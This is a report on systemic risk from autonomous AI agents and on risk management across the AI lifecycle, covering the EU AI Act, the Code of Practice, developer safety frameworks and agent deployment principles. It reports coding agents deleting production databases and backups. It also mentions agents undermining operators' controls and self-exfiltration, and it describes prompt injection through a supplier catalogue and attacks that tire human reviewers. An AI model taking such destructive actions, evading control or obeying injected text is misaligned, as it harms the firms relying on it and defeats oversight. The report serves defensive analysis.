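# Systemic risk from autonomous AI at scale, and risk management across the AI lifecycle

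## Systemic risk, autonomy and the risk-management cycle: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take a series of actions, such as running code, sending messages or placing orders. Firms increasingly let agents act without a person approving each step, and many of their applications run on the same few models. Systemic risk from autonomous AI is the risk that a fault in such systems harms far more people and firms than those where it began. The main response in laws, standards and company policies is lifecycle risk management, which means repeatedly finding, analysing, judging, reducing and monitoring risk throughout a system's life, from design to retirement.

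On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Founder Jer Crane says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours and also disrupted PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

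Now suppose the fault lay in the model, and thousands of firms ran agents on it. An update that made the model misread one common instruction could cause deletions at many of them within the same hour. Ordinary software has already failed in roughly this way. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, cite the security firm CrowdStrike's faulty update, which crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide. Someone had to repair each device by hand.

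PocketOS's loss is an example of local risk, the risk of harm confined to the user, firm or task where a system fails. The shared fault is an example of systemic risk, the risk of harm that spreads from one place to others or strikes many at once. The border between the two is not perfectly sharp, since PocketOS's customers suffered too, but the number of people affected does not determine whether a failure is systemic. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025), yet the failure was local because it involved one database in one experiment.

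### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Three groups of writers use the phrase for different things, and arguments about AI often slide from one meaning to another.

Economists use "systemic risk" for financial distress that spreads or that hits many institutions at once. De Bandt and Hartmann (2000), in *Systemic Risk*, a survey for the European Central Bank, separate a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, the failure of one bank or market, or bad news about it, leads step by step to serious damage at others. Such an event is "strong" if those hit later fail even though they were sound before the first shock. The broad sense also includes severe shocks that damage many institutions simultaneously. De Bandt and Hartmann do not limit the idea to finance, and their most natural illustration is an epidemic.

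Contagion and common shocks call for different remedies. A central bank that spots contagion early can stop it by lending to the one bank in trouble, whereas a shock to the whole economy calls for measures across the market. Yet De Bandt and Hartmann found that many tests for bank contagion had not ruled out a common cause behind joint failures. AI agents present a similar problem. In contagion, a fault, false belief or compromise passes from one agent to another, and isolating the first agent may end it. In common exposure, many agents depend on the same component, so isolating one agent does nothing for the rest.

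The EU's AI Act gives the phrase a narrower legal meaning. The definition, point 65 in the European Commission's *Article 3* (the official online text of the Act's definitions), has three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
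- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the firms that build on it.

Separate criteria determine which models the Act treats as carrying such risk. On a literal reading, the definition would exclude a failure that affected thousands of agents built on an older, less capable model, because that failure is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

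The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses "systemic risks" in a third sense, to mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Its two main examples are disruption of labour markets and threats to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Such harm can occur without any system malfunctioning. Several studies found that employment fell among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations, and every system involved may have worked as its makers intended. The report covers the dependence of many sectors on a few models separately, listing "single points of failure" among the institutional challenges.

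From here on, systemic risk means the risk of harm that spreads through many parts of an economy or society, or strikes many parts at once. This extends the broad financial sense of the term beyond finance. It includes failures of older models, which the EU's wording may miss. The report covers slow changes in work and judgement only where they affect systemic failures, for instance where people lose the skills they need to supervise agents. Any use of the EU's legal definition is labelled as such.

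### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Lawmakers and researchers both treat it as a matter of degree. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy", and *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) sets out a simple scale for financial institutions that must track the risks in their models.

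| Rung | What a person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approves every action before it happens |
| 2 | May step in before a time limit; after that, the action goes ahead |
| 3 | Reviews the collected logs of actions once a day |
| 4 | Sees only exceptions; routine actions go unreviewed |
| 5 | Reviews no individual actions |

The ladder is one proposal, and other scales could draw the levels differently. Its most important break is between rungs 2 and 3. Up to rung 2, a person can still prevent an action if the time limit is long enough and somebody is watching. From rung 3 upward, people review routine actions after they happen. Someone checking the logs daily would have discovered a nine-second deletion only after the data was gone.

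A rung describes an arrangement between people and a system, so the same model can be on rung 1 at one firm and rung 5 at another. The rung alone doesn't determine how much damage an agent can do. Narayanan and Nagaraj score potential impact separately, from 1 for looking up information with no further action to 10 for direct write access to a trading system without human confirmation. They also score the agent's tools, weighting each by its severity and capping the total so that a long list of harmless tools cannot make an agent look dangerous. Similarly, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the danger from loss of control depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. Together these determine an agent's blast radius, meaning how much one harmful action can reach. At PocketOS the blast radius included the backups, because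 of permissions more than autonomy.

By late 2026, developers were running agents high on this ladder. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". The incidents it covers include cases where an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's controls. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, lists the increasing deployment and capabilities of autonomous agents among the past year's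 key developments. Guidance of this kind is good evidence that agents work with little supervision, but it gives little indication of how many do.

### What scale consists of

Scale is how many copies, users, actions and organisations depend on a system or its underlying model. These components do not all raise risk in the same way.

A trained model is a file of numbers, so a provider can run many copies of it at once. These copies share whatever weaknesses training left in the model, whereas human clerks doing the same work would each make different mistakes. The copies do not behave identically, since, as Narayanan and Nagaraj stress, an agent can take a different path on each run of the same task. But the same underlying tendencies shape every run.

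The more people use an AI system, the more people a fault in it can affect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, but use varied widely, from over half the working-age population in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to under a tenth in many lower-income economies.

The faster a system acts, the more can happen before anyone reacts. Finance has the longest experience of this. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US stock index futures plunged amid high-speed trading. Cecchetti and colleagues note that such crashes have so far done limited damage, with prices soon recovering and few institutions affected. They worry that AI could bring similar speed to parts of the financial system that still react at a human pace.

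Shared components, such as models, cloud services, coding tools and data sources, deserve separate treatment because they make failures coincide. Suppose a fleet (a population of agents considered together, whoever runs them) consists of 10,000 agents, each at a different firm, and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a destructive error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten firms a day suffer one, and the rest can carry on and perhaps take over the victims' customers. If every error comes from a single shared fault, all 10,000 firms fail together on one day in a thousand, and nothing happens on the other days. The average is ten failures a day in both cases. A firm can't tell which case it is in by testing only its own agent, because that agent's risk is the same in both. Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes.

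### The risk-management cycle

Much of the response to autonomous AI systems adapts methods that organisations used to manage risk long before AI. A common starting point is ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard's process in five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

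A firm that wants a coding agent might go through the five stages as follows. In planning, it decides what the agent is for, whose losses count and how much loss it will accept. In identification, it looks for sources of harm, such as a password that allows the agent to delete data. In analysis, it estimates how likely a deletion is and how bad it would be. In evaluation, it compares that estimate with the limits it set in planning. In mitigation, it lowers the risk until it is acceptable, perhaps by taking away the agent's right to delete data and keeping backups with a second provider. These measures are called safeguards, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. The firm monitors, reports and consults throughout all five stages, and can return to an earlier stage if it learns something that requires it.

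Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, while ISO 31000's broader term "treatment" also covers transferring or accepting a risk. For example, a firm that buys insurance against data deletion has treated the risk but not mitigated it, because the insurance doesn't make its data any safer.

The planning stage is especially important for systemic risk. If each of 10,000 firms counts only its own losses, each may reasonably accept a one-in-a-thousand risk, and nobody examines what happens if they all fail on the same day. Competition does little to correct this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which many of the potential harms fall on third parties, so companies have too little reason to pay to prevent them. A well-run cycle inside each deployer (the body that puts a system to use) is therefore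 not enough to control systemic risk. A developer (the body that builds the model or agent) or public authority with a view of the whole fleet also has to run the cycle.

The best-known American scheme, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the same work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is the central part of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Governing covers policies, roles and culture, and applies throughout the other three functions. Mapping establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect, which should provide enough knowledge for a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measuring means testing and tracking the risks found, and managing means acting on the results. Mapping roughly corresponds to ISO's planning and identification, measuring to analysis, and managing to mitigation, but NIST does not intend its functions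 as a checklist or a fixed sequence. NIST was revising the framework in mid-2026.

### From a single check to a lifecycle

The older and simpler alternative is to test a system once, before release, but for an agent the result is soon out of date. Narayanan and Nagaraj give several reasons: the company that supplies the underlying model can change it without the deployer changing anything, someone can rewrite the agent's standing instructions without triggering a new review, and a test covers only the paths the agent took during it. Systemic risk adds another reason. After release, more firms come to depend on a model and they give it more tasks, so even an unchanged model can become a greater risk.

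Tests can also miss faults that were there from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers further trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

Lifecycle risk management keeps the check before release but makes it one of several release gates, which are points where specified evidence is required before a system may be trained further, released or given more autonomy. It also adds monitoring between the gates and a planned retirement at the end. NIST asks for procedures to phase systems out safely, which matters when other firms rely on them. The approach has a clear weakness in that monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the findings, and repairing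 a widely used model disrupts everyone who depends on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that there is limited evidence so far on how well AI risk management works in practice.

The risk-management cycle includes evaluation, secure deployment and human oversight. Evaluation means testing what a model or agent can do and how it tends to behave. NIST calls for it both before deployment and regularly during operation. Secure deployment means limiting what an agent can reach and do, and protecting it from attackers, so that a failure stays small. Human oversight means having people watch the system, approve its riskier actions and stop it if necessary. These people need the knowledge, time and authority to intervene.

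Accountability means that identifiable people and organisations answer for decisions about risk and for the harm that follows. NIST assigns responsibility for those decisions to an organisation's executive leadership. Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations are involved. The PocketOS deletion involved PocketOS itself, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the model and a cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the cloud provider let the call that deleted the database delete the backups too.

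## The rules for companies that develop the most capable models

A firm that deploys an agent can restrict what the agent can access, but it usually can't fix the underlying model. The model's developer can, and a fix benefits every agent that runs on the model. The EU, California and New York have placed duties directly on developers, and the EU's are the most detailed.

### How the EU classifies a model

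The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" in the Act's legal sense, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text with amendments up to July 2026, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that it does once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

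A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly over the threshold. Developers plan these quantities in advance, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that under the Act's recitals they are expected to know before they finish a model whether it will cross the threshold. A developer may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

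For the second route, the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also lists autonomy, scalability, the tools a model can use, and its number of business and end users. The Annex sets a numerical threshold only for reach. It presumes a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. In guidance on agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for a designation, but the Annex sets no threshold for either.

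Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The developer must also track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. Separate duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

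Article 55 does not specify a method, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, provides one. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a full risk management cycle that a developer must complete before release and repeat when circumstances change.

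Identification comes first. The developer lists the risks that could stem from its model, drawing on the Code's catalogue of harms, its own monitoring and reports of past incidents, and then writes scenarios for each. Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
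- cyberattacks that a model makes easier or carries out
- harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Of the four risks, loss of control concerns autonomous agents most directly. An accidental failure of thousands of agents built on one model isn't one of the four, so a developer will consider it only if the developer's own search identifies it.

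To analyse risks, the developer tests the model, gathers outside evidence such as incident records and expert opinion, and estimates how likely and severe each harm is. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The Code allows rough estimates, given either as ranges of probabilities and amounts in euros or as words such as "moderate".

The developer then compares the results with tiers it set in advance. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. For a coding model, one tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Such tiers are called capability thresholds, and reaching one calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The comparison must include a safety margin, because tests may miss some of what a model can do and attackers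 may get around its safeguards.

Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that setting the criteria beforehand at least prevents them from changing how much risk they tolerate when a release is near. That protection is partial, since the Code allows developers to revise their frameworks if they record what they changed and why.

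Safeguards may include cleaning the training data, filtering what goes into and comes out of the model, and opening access gradually, starting with vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The developer also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from outside thieves and insiders.

The developer may proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and judgement. This rule applies to further development and use as well as sale, so it also covers models that never leave the company. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer normally has to give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a report that justifies the decision and lists the foreseeable conditions under which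 the justification would no longer hold.

After release, the developer keeps gathering information on how people use the model and what it does. The developer must give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to one already found safe. It must also update its report if the model's tools, or the way other firms build the model into their systems, change materially. Even without such a change, it must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

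Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
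| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting deadline starts to run once there is a reasonable suspicion that a model was involved. Developers may report several similar incidents together, which suits a fault that affects many firms at once. But if a shared fault caused thousands of small losses, none of them serious alone, there might be no deadline for reporting it.

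### Who has signed, and how enforcement stands

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI also signed. In early 2026, Wikipedia's article on the code listed xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only and did not list Meta or the Chinese developers as signatories.

A company that does not sign the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it loses an easier way of demonstrating compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

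The obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

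### Capability thresholds inside companies

Several developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the frameworks and the Code now resemble each other. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has published a template for such a framework. The template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), takes most of its structure from the Code.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two main thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For example, a model that could find and exploit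 unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help would need safeguards during development, because someone could steal it or misuse it inside the company before release.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels", and the company runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches one. Once a model reaches a level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and the company reviews it before an external launch. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. This version added a level for harmful manipulation, which is also one of the EU's four compulsory risks.

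Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short of what a capability threshold required. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on regular public reports about risk. It also makes any delay depend partly on competition. A contributor to the forum discussion *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* reads the policy as requiring delay if Anthropic had a dangerous model and a two-month lead.

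OpenAI's framework has a similar clause that allows it to adjust its requirements, subject to conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company's reason is plausible, because holding back alone may achieve little if a less careful rival goes ahead. But if each developer's requirements depend on the others', all of them may loosen their requirements together, and firms that spread their agents across several models would get less protection than they expect.

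### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, secures the model weights, and manages risk from using its models internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report on its assessment of catastrophic risk.

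Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 53, developers set their own thresholds and can release models without state approval, but they must publish their rules and follow them.

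The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers some autonomous actions by models. The definition requires that a model contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it. If AI agents accidentally deleted data at thousands of firms, the incident might fall outside the definition however large the loss, because it might involve neither an attack nor a model evading control.

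New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

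### The pacing proposals of November 2026

By autumn 2026, some developers were asking for stricter requirements than any of these laws impose. On September 29, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of commitments to safety practices. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), outlined federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

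The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei would also let the government block releases, internal deployments and frontier training runs that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. The Code of Practice already requires a developer to stop in such a case, but the developer decides whether the risk is unacceptable.

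Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He wants federal law to leave the states free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he thinks Anthropic's own safety standards remain badly inadequate.

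*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two steps of its own. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei, the company's CEO, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

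The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long such measures would delay that progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because research continues during the delay. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research, the estimated delay is about two weeks for the full automation of that research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

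These estimates come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. They also leave out most of the delay's intended benefits. If six weeks' work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay is useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

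Some critics want a longer slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. He supports giving government the power to block models, but doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

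David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms can afford and new competitors can't. He argues that the costs are fixed, so a large company with a single family of models can absorb them, but ordinary businesses with their many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Amodei had answered an earlier version of this charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies while helping smaller ones, and that many of the rules it supports exempt firms with low revenue or small training budgets (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

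Existing law gives Amodei's reply some support. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. The many custom models Sacks describes would mostly avoid both sets of duties. Sacks's argument is stronger for a well-funded start-up that trains one very large model and would have to pay for auditors and embedded evaluators before it earned much. Exemptions also carry risks, since safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

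### Is training compute a good test?

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but critics doubt that it tracks risk. A strong example for them is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that rivalled leading Western ones when it was released in December 2024. Its technical report lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which by the rule of thumb above means about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or more time to reason on each task.

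Defenders of the compute threshold reply that it is only a first filter. A regulator can check compute early and easily, whereas a capability test needs a working model and may miss some capabilities. The European Commission must also amend the threshold when technological change requires it, and its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial figure. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII.

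Compute seems a defensible way to choose which developers to examine for dangerous capabilities, provided the Commission keeps the threshold current. It is a much weaker guide to common exposure, which depends on how many agents rely on a model and what they are allowed to do. A cheap model of modest ability that runs agents at 10,000 firms could cause a wider failure than a far larger one that only a few researchers use. The Commission could designate the cheap model because of its reach, but the Act defines systemic risk narrowly, so it isn't clear that the developer would then have to assess an ordinary fault.

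### Harm that arises between systems

The second objection is that the rules examine each model separately and so can miss risks that arise when agents interact. Suppose one company's purchasing agents and another's selling agents each pass every test alone, but react to each other in a way that drives prices sharply up. Neither developer may have released a model with an unacceptable risk, and reviewers might find nothing to fix in either model.

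The Code of Practice partly addresses this. Its safety chapter applies to developers of models, not of AI systems, but under its recitals developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, the software that others will build around the model. Its appendix lists a model's tendency to collude or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. Its examples of safeguards include ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identification for models, special communication protocols and incident monitoring tools.

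These provisions give a willing developer good reason to test its agents in groups, but the safeguards for groups are only examples, and the developer may choose others instead. A developer is well placed to notice common exposure because it can look for the same fault across its own customers. But contagion is harder for it to trace, because contagion may pass through agents that run on several companies' models, and no single developer holds the records of all of them. The AI Office receives reports from every signatory and could compare them, but none of the Code's ten commitments requires anyone to assess all the companies' agents together.

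## The rules for building, releasing and running AI agents

A model's developer can make the model safer, but the firms that build, host and use agents decide which databases an agent can write to and how much money it can spend. Most of the rules for those decisions are still voluntary guidance. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) collect much of that guidance and set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They compared the practices that large developers and cloud companies describe with what governments and standards bodies recommend, and looked for points on which several had agreed independently. They call the findings exploratory. A practice that many companies adopt is probably workable, but its adoption alone doesn't show that it prevents accidents.

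Four kinds of organisation build, release and run AI agents. The model developer trains the underlying model. The agent developer adds the tools, memory and software that turn the model into an agent. The deployer puts the agent to use, and the cloud platform supplies the computers it runs on. One company may fill several of these roles.

An invented example shows how the principles work together. A group of five hospitals wants an agent to buy its supplies. It licenses one from a software company, which built it on another firm's model, and runs it on rented cloud servers.

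### Design: permissions, identity and records

Least privilege means an agent has only the permissions its current task requires. In ordinary computer security, an administrator often sets an account's permissions once, but an agent's permissions should change with its task, and any wider access should need explicit authorisation. When the hospital group's agent reorders gloves, it can read stock levels and approved suppliers' catalogues and place orders, but it can't open patient records or change a supplier's bank details.

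The agent developer limits how often the agent can use each tool and builds a check that runs before each use. The hospital group sets the spending limits and decides which actions need fresh authorisation. The cloud platform provides a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network. Anthropic's engineers argue that an agent needs both restrictions, because a compromised agent with open access to either files or the network can use it to get around the restriction on the other.

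A deployer that runs an open-source agent on its own machines takes on more of this work. Huawei Cloud warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the host machine with its user's permissions unless someone isolates it. An attacker who compromises the agent then controls the whole machine.

Traceable identity means that people can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. Each agent has its own identifier, and its credentials are narrow in scope, expire after a set time and can't be passed to another agent. The purchasing agent presents proof that it is an agent acting on the purchasing manager's behalf, rather than logging in as the manager, and a supplier can check that proof before accepting an order.

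The agent developer builds the system that issues credentials, and the hospital group renews and revokes them. The cloud platform ties each credential to one environment so that a thief can't use it elsewhere. The model developer should announce material changes to the model so that deployers can check their agents again.

Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct what an agent did. The agent developer builds logs that record the agent's inputs, the tools it used, the results and, where feasible, its intermediate reasoning. The hospital group protects the logs against tampering and sets up alerts for unusual entries. The logs also need to be secured against attackers because they can contain sensitive information. If several agents handle one order, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their records consistent.

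### Testing and release

Validated deployment means the evidence required for release depends on how autonomous the agent is, what it can do and how sensitive its setting is. The agent developer builds realistic test environments, the deployer sets the criteria and chooses the agent's level of autonomy, and outside evaluators independently check the results.

The hospital group first has to judge how bad a failure could be. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. It puts healthcare in the top tier, where harm is irreversible, and managing financial accounts one tier lower, where losses are serious but recoverable. A purchasing agent belongs partly in each, because the group can get back money lost to a mistaken invoice, but a patient who goes without a drug may not recover. It would make sense to set a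 stricter release gate for critical drugs than for paper towels.

At the gate, the group runs the agent on a copy of last year's purchasing data. Anthropic recommends exact automatic checks where possible, grading by another AI model where necessary, and human review where the results need further validation. Here, a program can check quantities and prices, a model can grade the agent's messages to suppliers, and a buyer can review a sample of the model's grades. Suppose the agent gets 998 of 1,000 repeat orders right but chooses an unsuitable substitute in 60 of 400 out-of-stock cases. The group would then let the agent place repeat orders alone but require a buyer's approval for every substitute.

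Adversarial resilience is an agent's ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks. A common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a supplier could put a line in its catalogue telling purchasing agents to choose its most expensive product. Current models don't reliably separate such text from their users' instructions. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model.

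Each organisation tests the part it controls by simulating attacks on it. The model developer tests the model before release, and the agent developer tests the complete agent and repeats the tests as the agent's abilities change. The hospital group tests its own connections to suppliers, including by simulating a compromised supplier. Cloud platforms can scan for known vulnerabilities. Attackers may also target the people who approve an agent's actions. Google DeepMind's researchers describe attacks that tire reviewers with repeated requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

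Multi-agent stability is resilience against failures caused by interactions between agents. Suppose the hospital group also runs a forecasting agent. The purchasing agent orders extra gloves before a holiday. The forecasting agent treats the larger order as a sign of rising demand and raises its forecast, so the purchasing agent orders still more.

The published safeguards mostly limit how far such a spiral can go. They include limits on how much a failure can affect, how many agents can run at once and how far they can pass a task along. Developers can also keep each agent's working information separate, so an error in one is less likely to reach the others. The agent developer sets the rules for delegation, and the deployer tests its agents together even if each has passed alone. But if the loop runs through a supplier's agent, the hospital group can't test it without the supplier's help.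 The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that commercial secrecy can make such joint tests difficult.

### Monitoring and control in use

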